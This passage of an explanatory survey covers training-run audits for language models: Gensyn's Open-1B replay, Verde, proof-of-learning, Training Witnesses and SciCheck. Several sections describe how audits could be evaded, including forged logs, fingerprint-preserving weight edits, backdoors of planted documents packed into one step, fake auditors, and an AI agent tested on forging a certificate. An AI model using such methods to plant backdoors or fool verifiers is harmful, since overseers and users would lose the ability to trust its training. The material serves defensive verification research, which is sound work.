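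They tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. For each model, they tried every pairing of three GPUs, an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti, as trainer and auditor. Every pair ended with identical 32-bit weights. When they rounded without a log, the trainer's and auditor's weights diverged.

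| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, five entries packed into a byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Log per step after further compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |

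The extra time is modest, but the logs are very large. ResNet-50 trained for about 78,000 steps, so at 96 megabytes a step the whole log would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes, for a model that takes up less than 100 megabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries per step to correct its rounding, but nobody could tell in advance which 25. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, to 26 bits, the auditor needed no corrections and the accuracy did not change. Dropping the log still wouldn't be safe, because a single result on the wrong side of a rounding boundary in a longer run would change the hash.

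The log also gives the trainer some influence over the audit. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could choose the directions of the close roundings to try to obtain a model with some preferred property. The researchers thought this danger was small because there are few such roundings and the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. They also found that changing the order of the data moved the weights about 120 times further than changing the GPU did, so a client who would accept any data order has little reason to worry about rounding.

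That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the distance between weights doesn't show how a model behaves. Summers and Dinneen also found that rounding differences could matter as much as the order of the data, although they trained for longer. The auditor's rule, as written, doesn't tell auditors to check that their own result was near a boundary before they follow the log, so a dishonest trainer could shift any logged result by one unit in its last digit. Auditors could prevent this by rejecting a logged direction whenever their own result was too far from the boundary.

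### Narrowing a dispute to a few steps

If the final weights don't match, the trainer and the auditor may each blame the other. A court can't settle the dispute by repeating the whole run, so Srivastava and colleagues adapted a procedure that other researchers had designed for blockchains.

Both parties arrange their hashes of the weights in a tree like the one in a transparency log. If the roots match, the weights matched at every point where the parties took a hash. If they don't, the auditor compares the parties' hashes one level below the root and follows the earlier branch that differs, repeating this at each level. The search ends at the first checkpoint where the parties' weights differ, and the parties agree on the checkpoint just before it.

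With a hash every five steps, as in the timing tests, ResNet-50's run would need about 15,600 hashes, and the auditor could find the disputed interval in 14 rounds. A judge then only has to look at five steps of training. If the parties hash the weights after every step, the search narrows to a single step. A trainer who does not reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and the judge can penalize an auditor who raised a false alarm.

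This works only if honest parties get identical hashes, which is why the log is necessary. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, had the auditor compare the weights themselves and accept small differences. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers defeated it. Saving all of GPT-2's weights would also take 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the log.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust an auditor, but they were far slower. One such system took 22 minutes to prove a training step on 16 images for a classifier with 10 million weights, while Srivastava and colleagues needed about six seconds to train and audit a comparable step.

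### Fixing the order, or making it irrelevant

Software developers had either held a varying factor constant, as Gitian did with the clock, or made the output independent of it, as Perry did when he sorted Firefox's file lists. Chen and colleagues used only the first approach, saving the random bytes, fixing the order of the additions, and keeping the same GPU.

Srivastava and colleagues combined rounding with a log. Rounding makes most results independent of the GPU, and the log supplies the rest. The finished model still depends on the trainer's hardware, since a second trainer with another GPU and no log would end up with a different model. The log is therefore a declared input, but unlike a seed or a compiler version, it can't be written before the run.

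Rhyner and colleagues took the second approach further by adding numbers exactly. If the three-digit machine could keep 100.8 in full and round only at the end, it would get 101 in any order. Exact addition is normally slow, but the 4-bit numbers in their system are small multiples of a shared unit, so their products are easy to add without rounding. In one test, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fitted exactly into the ordinary 32-bit total. The software checks which results are certain to be exact and recalculates the others by a slower method. Training for 200 steps produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. At the larger batch sizes, training took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than it did without exact addition.

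| Source of variation | Hold it constant | Make the result independent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Publish the seed, or save the random bytes as Chen and colleagues did | Compute each number from the seed and its position in the list |
| Order of addition in a GPU | Use the same type of GPU with deterministic functions | Add exactly and round once, as Rhyner and colleagues do |
| Choice of algorithm | Switch off automatic selection | Use exact addition, which gives the same sum with any algorithm |
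| Number of data-loading workers | Use the same number | Set one order for the whole run, then divide it among the workers |
| Communication between machines | Fix the method and the number of GPUs | Combine exact partial sums |

Keeping the training setup constant usually adds less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models, but its results match only if the hardware and the division of work among GPUs stay the same. Users who follow vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training runs, choose one communication method in advance, forbid nondeterministic algorithms and fix the size of a matrix library's working memory. They also have to uninstall a fast routine called FlashAttention 3.

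Such settings are useful inside a company that can repeat a run on its own machines. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares training runs bit for bit to find bugs in production systems, because averages such as the loss are too noisy to show where a run went wrong. An outside auditor may not have the same GPUs, and so needs results that don't depend on which GPUs are used.

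The 2022 and 2024 methods are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues tested their method on classifiers no larger than 279 megabytes, and Srivastava and colleagues left training across several GPUs to future work. Later researchers have made entire pretraining runs replayable, including Open-1B's run on 48 GPUs. For that run, Gensyn made every type of hardware it supports add numbers in the same order.

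## Open-1B: a training run that outsiders can replay step by step

Open-1B is the closest thing yet to a reproducible build of a language model. Gensyn released it in September 2026 and published the base model's weights, the whole pretraining corpus, the training and testing code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. It also published a hash for every step, covering that step's data, gradients, weights and optimizer averages. A program called the audit harness repeats a chosen step and compares the hashes. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers, and ordinary PC and server processors.

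No volunteer can repeat the whole run over a weekend, as they could a Bitcoin Core build, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to certify a few steps each. An auditor confirms step 401, for example, by loading the state that Gensyn saved after step 400, running step 401 on the declared data, and getting the hash that Gensyn published for step 401. If other auditors confirm all the other steps, and somebody generates the initial weights from the seed, the final weights must have come from the declared inputs, even though nobody repeated the whole run.

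### Verde: two trainers and a referee

The method comes from *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Gensyn staff and collaborators. According to Gensyn's summary of the paper, the company was building a global market where anyone could rent out computing power, from a data center to a MacBook, and needed a way to check the work of suppliers it had no reason to trust.

The researchers borrowed refereed delegation, which others had developed for ordinary programs. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, for example if two trainers each complete 8,000 steps and their final hashes don't match, a referee with a modest computer steps in. The referee compares hashes to find where the runs diverged, much as in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, and works out who is wrong.

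1. Each trainer has kept a hash for every 400th step, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers repeat those with a hash every 20 steps, then repeat the 20 disputed steps with a hash for each, and the referee finds the exact step where they diverged.
2. The trainers repeat that one step and list every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
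3. If the trainers performed different operations, the referee checks the model's design, which the client supplied. If they used different inputs, the referee asks for proof that the inputs came from the agreed state or from an earlier operation. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs that one operation.

In this example, each trainer repeats 421 steps, about 5% of the run. The judge in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme had to rerun at least one full training step, whereas Verde's referee needs only about 1% of the compute required to run the model.

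The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee still accepts one of the false results. Open-1B had a single trainer, Gensyn, so the honest party has to be an auditor, and at least one honest auditor has to check each step.

### Making every machine round the same way

Replay also requires honest parties to get identical bits on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps ("reproducible operators") for this purpose. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time. For Open-1B, Gensyn extended it to smaller number formats and to a cluster of 48 GPUs.

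RepOps's basic technique is to add the terms within each sum of a matrix multiplication in a fixed order, while letting the GPU compute the separate sums in parallel and in any order. Other causes of variation needed their own rules.

| Cause | RepOps rule |
|---|---|
| Order of addition | Add the terms of each sum in the same order on all hardware |
| One rounding or two for a × b + c | Always multiply, round, add and round again |
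| Subnormal numbers | Replace them with zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do |
| Random numbers | Compute each one from the seed and its position in the list |
| Averages | Multiply by a stored reciprocal instead of dividing |

The rule about averages addresses a difference in how machines divide. An ordinary processor rounds the true quotient, so a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 8 divided by 3 as 2.67. NVIDIA's software instead multiplies by the reciprocal of the divisor, which the same machine would store as 0.333, giving 2.66. RepOps makes every machine use the reciprocal. When hardware differs in capability, Gensyn's general policy is to make all machines behave like the least capable one.

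Gensyn also reduced the problem by rounding weights and other values to one of 256 levels in most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications. These levels are stored as whole numbers in a format called int8. Sums of whole numbers are exact, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. RepOps can therefore use the GPU's fast tensor cores and still produce identical results. On one machine with eight GPUs, the int8 version ran about 1.8 times as fast as RepOps did with 16-bit numbers.

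But int8 made training less stable. The model originally learned the spacing between its 256 levels along with its weights. After about 2,000 steps, the spacing in the first part of the model had drifted so far that rounding errors overwhelmed the weights. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step, which takes about 2% more time. In another trial, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The researchers found that their int8 attention code was returning zero for some gradients and rewrote it. They avoided the standard remedy for instability in low-precision training, which is to round up or down at random, because the optimizer would then have needed a reproducible random number generator too.

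### A data stream that ignores the cluster

An auditor with one GPU also has to process the same text as the cluster, in the same order. Gensyn therefore defines the training data as a single sequence, and three random number generators determine its order. The first chooses which source supplies the next document: web pages, educational web pages, code, or science and mathematics. The second shuffles the files within each source, and the third shuffles the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on fixed properties of the run, such as its global seed and the names of the sources. Gensyn hashes the names with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function gives different results for the same name each time the program starts.

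The data loader cuts the joined documents into pieces of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions, and then divides the pieces among the GPUs. With 48 GPUs, each one takes every 48th piece. Each checkpoint comes with a short record of how far the loader had read into each source, so an auditor can start from any checkpoint without processing the earlier data.

This arrangement lets outsiders check some things without a GPU. The published corpus has about 450 billion tokens, but the run used only 400 billion and never repeated a document, so about a ninth of the text went unused. A publisher that finds its article in the corpus could work out from the seed whether the run used it, and at which step. Nobody could do this with an ordinary data loader unless the developer had logged every batch.

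### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

Gensyn trained Open-1B on six machines with eight GPUs each. At each step in the main phase of training, every GPU processed six groups of four sequences, for a total of 1,152. The cluster then had to combine the gradients from all 48 GPUs in an order that a single device could repeat.

When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on one device, the result differed from that of NVIDIA's communication library by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change a hash. They replaced the library's method with two of their own. Within a machine, each GPU is responsible for one section of the gradient. The GPUs first exchange sections without adding anything, and then each adds the eight versions of its own section in order. Between machines, the GPUs add the results in pairs, then add the sums of those pairs.

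The harness goes through the same additions one at a time.

1. It loads a checkpoint with the weights, the optimizer's averages and the position in the data.
2. It acts as the first GPU, processes that GPU's six groups in turn, and adds up their gradients, each multiplied by one sixth.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first machine, adding each gradient to a running total. It then multiplies the total by one eighth.
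4. It repeats this for the other five machines. As the totals arrive, it adds the first to the second and the third to the fourth, then adds those two sums together. It adds the fifth to the sixth, and adds that to the sum of the first four.
5. It multiplies the result by one sixth, updates the weights and computes the hash.

The pairing also saves memory because the harness can combine totals as they become ready. With eight machines, it would need to keep at most four gradients at once, and it moves waiting gradients to disk.

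Gensyn's cluster layout is still a declared input. A run on three machines would have processed the same text but grouped the additions differently, so its weights would probably not have matched bit for bit. An auditor has to imitate the layout but doesn't need to own 48 GPUs.

### What exact replay cost

Donaghy and colleagues timed the same model on the same data with ordinary PyTorch, which uses 16-bit numbers, and with RepOps. The table shows thousands of tokens per second. The last column, calculated from their measurements, is PyTorch's speed divided by that of int8 RepOps with hashing.

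| Machines | PyTorch | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, int8 | RepOps, int8, with hashing | PyTorch's advantage without hashing | With hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 6.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 6.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 132.7 | 5.8 times | 7.0 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 169.4 | 5.2 times | 6.7 times |

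On one machine, RepOps with 16-bit numbers was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, which explains why Gensyn put up with the difficulties of int8.

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times, but that figure leaves out the time spent computing the hashes that an auditor would compare. Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step on any number of machines, or 21% of the time on six machines, because the software first copies the data from the GPUs to the main processor. Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs instead, which should remove most of this delay. The gap with PyTorch narrows on larger clusters partly because PyTorch lost speed on Gensyn's slow network, so it might have stayed wider on a faster one.

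The run took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, when it would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed. Because training was so slow, Gensyn also used fewer tokens than its rivals. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. OLMo averaged 31.9 on ten standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B. The largest gap was on trivia questions, where OLMo scored 50.1 and Open-1B 30.0, but Open-1B did better on a test of school science questions, scoring 36.2 to OLMo's 26.1.

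Donaghy and colleagues attribute the low scores to the smaller number of tokens. That is probably the main reason, but int8 may have contributed. When they trained the same model on the same data with ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, the final loss was about 0.2 lower than Open-1B's loss of about 2.6, a noticeable difference.

Arun and colleagues had measured a much smaller slowdown in 2025. RepOps made training a Llama model with about a billion weights 67% slower on one A100 GPU, though 374% slower on the T4, a card with less memory. In those tests both RepOps and PyTorch used 32-bit numbers, which are slow on any GPU. The Open-1B comparison was against a compiled 16-bit version of PyTorch, which is closer to what a developer would otherwise use.

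Cryptographic proofs still take far more computation than replay, but the gap is narrowing for proofs about a finished model's replies. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a system that Anthropic released in November 2026 can prove that a particular 400-billion-weight model wrote a particular reply, with about 72 times the normal work per GPU. Anyone can check such a proof in about 20 seconds without trusting an auditor. But the proof shows only which model produced the reply, not how the developer trained it.

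Most developers of open models don't attempt exact replay. *Project Greenhouse*, an October 2026 paper on building fully open search systems, still calls differences in hardware, software and nondeterministic operations "unavoidable" and expects them to lead to different weights. Open-1B shows that exact replay is possible, but it makes training several times slower.

### How long an audit takes

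Donaghy and colleagues don't report replay times, but we can estimate them from their speed measurements. A step in the main phase contains 4,718,592 tokens. Eight H100 GPUs, the type Gensyn used, process 42,100 tokens a second, so a step takes them 112 seconds. One H100 would need about eight times as long, or 15 minutes, not counting the time to load the checkpoint and compute the hash. The time per step varies because Gensyn used smaller batches at the start of the run and larger ones at the end.

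| Phase | Steps | Tokens per step | Time per step on one H100 | Time for the whole phase on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1,272 | 3.1 million | 10 minutes | 9 days |
| Main | 75,446 | 4.7 million | 15 minutes | 783 days |
| Late | 4,239 | 9.4 million | 30 minutes | 88 days |
| Total | 80,957 | | | 880 days |

One H100 would therefore take about 2.4 years to replay the run, and a thousand could do it in a day. Most volunteers have slower hardware, and one main-phase step would take two and a half hours on a GPU a tenth as fast.

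These times apply only to a step that comes directly after a checkpoint. An auditor who wants to check step 12,345 needs the state after step 12,344, but the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 12,300, so the auditor has to replay 45 steps. That takes an H100 about 11 hours. A randomly chosen main-phase step takes about 12.6 hours on average, and the last step before the next checkpoint takes about 25 hours. An auditor can replay any individual step on a single device, as Donaghy and colleagues write, but for 99 steps out of 100 the auditor has to replay others first.

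The extra steps an auditor replays to reach a particular one aren't wasted, because Gensyn published a hash for every step and the auditor can certify each of them. It therefore makes sense to audit all 100 steps between two checkpoints together. Gensyn could have avoided the extra work by publishing the state after every step, but at about 16 gigabytes each, the states would fill about 1.3 petabytes, compared with about 13 terabytes for the published checkpoints. Auditors could also pass states to one another. Someone who has replayed steps 12,301 to 12,344 could send the resulting state to the next auditor, who could check its hash against the published one instead of trusting the sender.

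### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose that *k* of the run's *T* steps are false, meaning that the published result of the step isn't what the declared recipe produces. If an auditor picks a step at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is 1 − *k*/*T*. If *n* auditors pick independently, the chance that every one of them misses is (1 − *k*/*T*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds a false step is therefore

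1 − (1 − *k*/*T*)ⁿ

For Open-1B, *T* is 80,957.

| Random audits | Chance of detection if one step is false | Chance of detection if 1% of steps are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 63% |
| 299 | 0.37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 80,957 | 63% | Practically certain |
| 242,500 | 95% | Practically certain |

A few hundred random checks would very probably expose a developer who had cheated in 1% of the steps. But one false step may be enough. The developer could replace the weights with altered ones partway through training and continue honestly from there, and every later step would pass. Auditors could notice a large change without replaying any steps, because the model's loss would jump, but they might miss a subtle one.

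A backdoor made of planted documents would also fit in a single step. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would fill less than a tenth of one main-phase batch, although an attack packed into one step might work less well than their scattered documents did.

Choosing steps independently at random is an inefficient way to find one false step. After 80,957 random audits, auditors would have checked some steps several times and missed about 37% of them. Checking every step at least once this way would take about 960,000 audits on average. If someone instead assigns a different step to each audit, 80,957 audits cover every step and are certain to find the false one.

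The formula also assumes that every step is equally easy to pick. Auditors with little time will prefer the steps directly after checkpoints, and a developer who expected this would cheat on other steps. Choosing whole 100-step intervals at random would solve that problem but take more work. If the false steps were 810 consecutive steps, they would affect nine or ten of the run's 810 intervals, and auditors would need about 270 random picks for a 95% chance of finding one. At 25 hours per interval, replaying those picks would take about a third of the work of replaying the entire run.

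Auditors who can't replay the whole run should probably start with its final steps. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, so a developer planting a backdoor would have reason to do it late. Replaying the 4,239 steps of the late phase would take one H100 about three months, or 90 H100s about a day.

### How much certainty the release provides

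The run ends in a single hash, which commits Gensyn to one account of the training, so the company can't change its story later. Donaghy and colleagues write that this hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", but the hash alone doesn't prove this, because a developer can publish hashes of a dishonest run as easily as those of an honest one. The proof comes from auditors replaying the steps, and it is complete only when they have replayed all of them.

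The paper reports no audits by outsiders. Gensyn has an audit app, but a public total of certified steps and an independent assessment of the run are both hard to find elsewhere. The best evidence so far comes from Gensyn itself. Engineering problems interrupted training six times, and after each restart the run repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of those steps to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. This is evidence that the cluster reproduces its own results, but not that an outsider's laptop would reproduce them.

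Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn's network runs betting markets in which an AI model decides who has won, and anyone can rerun the decision to check it. The network uses part of the trading fees to buy back its own cryptocurrency token. The company has good reason to make the technology work, because users who reran a decision and got a different answer would stop trusting the markets. But outsiders still need to test it, especially since all its speed figures come from Gensyn and its collaborators.

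Certificates from volunteers raise the same problem as Debian's rebuilders, because one person can use several names. A developer could invent auditors to certify its own false steps. This would be risky, since any real auditor could replay the same step and publish a contradictory result, but it would work if nobody else checked. To make this unlikely, several auditors from unconnected organisations would have to certify each step, which would multiply the 880 days.

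The audit also starts from the finished corpus, so it doesn't cover how the corpus was prepared. Gensyn made its own tokenizer and assembled the corpus from four public collections, applying a few filters but not removing any more duplicates. Repeating that work would take far less computation than the training did.

The most awkward detail is the status of RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues list it among the things they provide, but they call it "proprietary" in their conclusion and don't explain whether auditors may read, change and recompile its source code. If Gensyn and all the auditors use the same library, a fault or hidden instruction in it would affect the replay in the same way as the original run, like an infected compiler that every rebuilder shares.

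Exact arithmetic also offers a way to check the library. An auditor can replay a step on an Intel processor or an Apple GPU, so an attack hidden in NVIDIA's firmware would almost certainly cause a mismatch. Other developers could write a second library and compare its results with those of RepOps, much as Wheeler compared compilers. To write it without copying RepOps, they would need Gensyn to publish the exact order and rounding rules for every operation, including the int8 ones.

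## Training Witnesses and SciCheck: sampling and statistics in place of a full rerun

Exact arithmetic and hashing made Open-1B's training nearly seven times slower than ordinary PyTorch, and few developers will accept that. Other researchers leave the developer's arithmetic unchanged and make the audit less strict. The auditor either replays a few parts of the run and accepts results that differ from the developer's by no more than a set tolerance, or compares measurements from the run with those of an honest one. Donaghy and colleagues don't need a tolerance, because in their audit any difference changes the hash.

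### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first widely discussed scheme of this kind. It was meant to let a developer prove ownership of a stolen model, since the developer did the training and the thief has only the finished weights. It was also meant to let a company check training it had sent to computers it didn't control.

The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that a thief can't claim it first. To check a segment, the verifier loads one set of logged weights, repeats the steps up to the next set, and measures the distance between the result and the logged weights. The verifier replays only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data,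 because large jumps are rare in honest training but often result from a forger's shortcuts.

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. Jia and colleagues measured both with a small image classifier. On a scale where two independently trained models are 1 apart, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, and repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 0.955. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from logged weights. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error over the whole run to 0.57, but they lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with a larger classifier.

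Rounding logs and Open-1B's library later showed that a whole run can be reproduced exactly, which Jia and colleagues had concluded nobody could do, but their way of handling the starting weights is still useful. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the weights look like a sample from the declared distribution. In their experiments, the smaller classifier's weights failed this test after about seven training steps, and the larger one's failed after one. If the trainer started from an existing model, the verifier also needs that model's log, and so on back to random weights. In the earlier example, a developer who had secretly continued from its old model would have to hand over the old model's log, including the 40,000 withdrawn documents.

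### Forged logs

Zhang and colleagues soon forged logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included all seven of the scheme's designers, examined those forgeries in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that one forgery worked only when the verifier checked long segments, such as 100 steps, with a tolerance that let the weights be 10% off. It failed when they made the segments and the tolerance ten times smaller.

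They then produced their own forgeries, which took less compute and worked under different settings of the check. These forgeries exploited the verifier's tolerance for rounding noise. The rule of replaying the largest changes also helped, because a forger who knows the rule can influence which parts of the log the verifier checks.

A smaller tolerance stops more forgeries but rejects more honest trainers, and nobody has an exact account of how rounding noise spreads through a training run. Fang and colleagues concluded that no one can prove such a check secure until researchers understand training better. They suggested comparing the direction of each change as well as its size. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out a simpler problem, which is that a distance reduces billions of differences to one number, so many different sets of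 weights lie within the same tolerance of the logged weights.

### What Training Witnesses records

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids much of this trouble by replaying steps on the trainer's own machines during the run. A step is replayed on the GPU that performed it, so the two results can match without special arithmetic. The verifier receives a certificate, a long chain of signed records, and doesn't repeat any training.

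A recording program runs alongside the training program and does the following at each step.

1. It takes a fingerprint of the weights and hashes the optimizer's averages and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it takes a fingerprint of the new weights and hashes the new averages.
3. It computes a random number from a secret and a hash of everything it has recorded so far. If the number is below a set limit, it challenges the step. Liu and Sharma set the limit so that it challenges 1% of steps.
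4. To carry out a challenge, it runs the declared training step again from the saved state. It compares the fingerprint and all the optimizer's averages, and enters one randomly chosen weight in the certificate.
5. It signs the record, adds the hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

The trainer commits to a step's results before anyone can know whether the recorder will challenge that step. The recorder also saves a hash of the compiled training program and measures its size, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared documents inside the program.

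Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the recorder takes a fingerprint instead. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma call the fingerprint behavioural because it shows how each weight matrix responds to a few fixed inputs.

If a row has two weights, 3 and 4, and the fixed matrix has a single column with the values 0.6 and 0.8, the row's fingerprint is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If someone changes the first weight to 3.5, the fingerprint becomes 5.3. To hide the edit, they must also change the second weight to 3.625, which brings the fingerprint back to 5. If the fixed matrix has 20 columns, an edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter at least 21 weights in any row it touches.

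### How often it would be wrong

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes, assuming that a replay on the same hardware gives the same result. In a short test with 100 million weights, the training loss was identical with and without the recorder.

The chance of accepting a dishonest run depends on how the trainer cheats. A trainer who adds undeclared documents to a step also changes the optimizer's averages, so a challenge to that step would expose the addition. If 1% of steps are challenged, the chance that no false step is caught is 99% with one false step, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. The calculation is similar to the one for Open-1B's random audits.

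Liu and Sharma tested adding, removing and replacing training sequences, with the changes spread evenly over the run. They report near-certain detection at the amounts that earlier researchers had found necessary for a poisoning attack. If a developer put 250 planted documents into 250 different steps, the formula gives a 92% chance of catching at least one. If all 250 were in one step, the chance would be 1%, and the experiments don't cover an attack concentrated in that way.

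The proof is much weaker against a trainer who edits weights directly and chooses the edit so that the fingerprint doesn't change. A challenge then detects the edit only if the one weight it samples is among those affected. If the edit affects 21 weights out of 2 billion, the sample will almost certainly miss it, so the proof puts almost no limit on this kind of cheating.

Liu and Sharma rely on experiments here. They further trained a finished model with 100 million weights, trying to change its answers on chosen text while keeping its other answers and its fingerprint the same. They even restricted the changes to ones that should not affect the fingerprint. Every altered model they report still had a detectably different fingerprint, partly because real computers round numbers. In another test, they made structured changes to parts of the weights, and those that escaped detection barely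 affected the model's output. These results are encouraging, but Liu and Sharma tried only a few methods on a small model, and Jia and colleagues had also reported that the forgeries they tried gained nothing.

All of this depends on the recorder, which runs on the computer of the trainer it is supposed to check. The proofs assume a cryptographically secure link between the recorder and the training system, for which Liu and Sharma suggest a kind of cryptographic proof. The working version uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that it is hard to read or modify, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. To test this, they gave an AI agent running Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid but false certificate. It failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. A developer with a valuable model to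 protect could spend far longer trying.

### What it costs

Liu and Sharma timed the system on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. Training the largest, which they split across two H100 GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Most of the delay came from copying the optimizer's averages to CPU memory and writing the certificate.

The verifier needs no GPU. One processor core can check the certificate as it arrives, using the same amount of memory however long the run is. The certificate can be large, since it grows with the model and the number of steps, so the system sends it to the verifier during training instead of storing it on the training machine.

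These timings cover short stretches of training. The 19% figure comes from 100 million tokens, 1/4,000 of the number used in Open-1B's run. Still, the added time is a small fraction of the time Open-1B's method adds. It is smaller because this approach relies on trusting the recorder, whereas Open-1B's slower arithmetic lets an outsider replay a step on a different machine.

### Asking whether a document was used

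The certificate lets a verifier check whether a text was among the training data. For each batch, the recorder hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a certain length, which Liu and Sharma call a window. It computes each hash quickly from the previous one by dropping the first token and adding the next. The verifier hashes the windows of a document in the same way and looks for matches. A match shows that the passage was in a recorded batch, and if no window matches, the recorded data contains no unbroken passage of that length from the document.

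In the earlier example, a developer trained a new model without 40,000 withdrawn documents. A publisher could tokenize its article with the developer's tokenizer and search the certificate for matching windows. If each window is 50 tokens long, a 1,000-token article has 951 windows. If the developer used a copy with one altered token, at least 901 windows would still match, whereas a hash of the whole article would not. But the search would find nothing if the copy had a change every 40 tokens, because no 50-token passage would be intact. It would also miss a translation or a paraphrase. A shorter window would catch more edited copies but also match common phrases and standard legal notices.

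Liu and Sharma claim to protect against a false statement that a document was left out, but only if the verifier has the training data as well as the model. The publishers would therefore need the developer to let them or an auditor inspect the remaining 9.96 million documents.

The answer also covers only the recorded run. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning and expect the verifier to inspect the weights. If the developer had continued from the old model, every record could be accurate and the search would find no withdrawn articles, but the new model would still contain what the old one had learned from them. The verifier can check for this by regenerating the random starting weights from the declared seed, or by asking for a certificate of the earlier run. The search also can't trace a withdrawn article's influence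 on the tokenizer, or on practice text that the old model wrote.

One publisher with one article gets less assurance than all the publishers together. The recorder would almost certainly catch a developer that secretly trained on all 40,000 documents in different steps, but would have a 1% chance of catching one that secretly used a single article in a single step.

### SciCheck's reference run

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for scientists who want colleagues to confirm their model training. The scientist experiments freely, then posts a blueprint that fixes the data, model design, settings and procedure for one run. The scientist and a verifier each train a model from the blueprint. The verifier trains for the same number of steps but on less data, 30% of the scientist's in the paper's experiments.

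At each step both of them record 15 or 16 statistics, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The verifier trains a small neural network on the statistics from the reference run and uses it to find steps in the scientist's run that look unusual. The verifier also compares the two runs' average "effective signal", which measures how consistently the gradient's numbers point the same way:

effective signal = (mean of the gradient's numbers)² ÷ (mean of their squares)

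For the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 2 and the mean of the squares is 4.5, so the effective signal is 2²/4.5, or 0.89. If a dishonest scientist reverses the sign of one of the 2s, the mean falls to 1 and the effective signal to 0.22, a quarter of its original value. Nguyen and colleagues show that reversing a share *s* of the signs multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2*s*)². The verifier rejects a run if its effective signal is below 40% of the reference run's.

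The scientist also has to save checkpoints and publish a hash of them after each pass through the data. The verifier replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. The error for each segment is the distance between the replayed and recorded end points, divided by the distance the weights moved in the replay. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 is what the verifier would find if the scientist had recorded no movement. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found when replaying segments of the reference run.

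### What the experiments found

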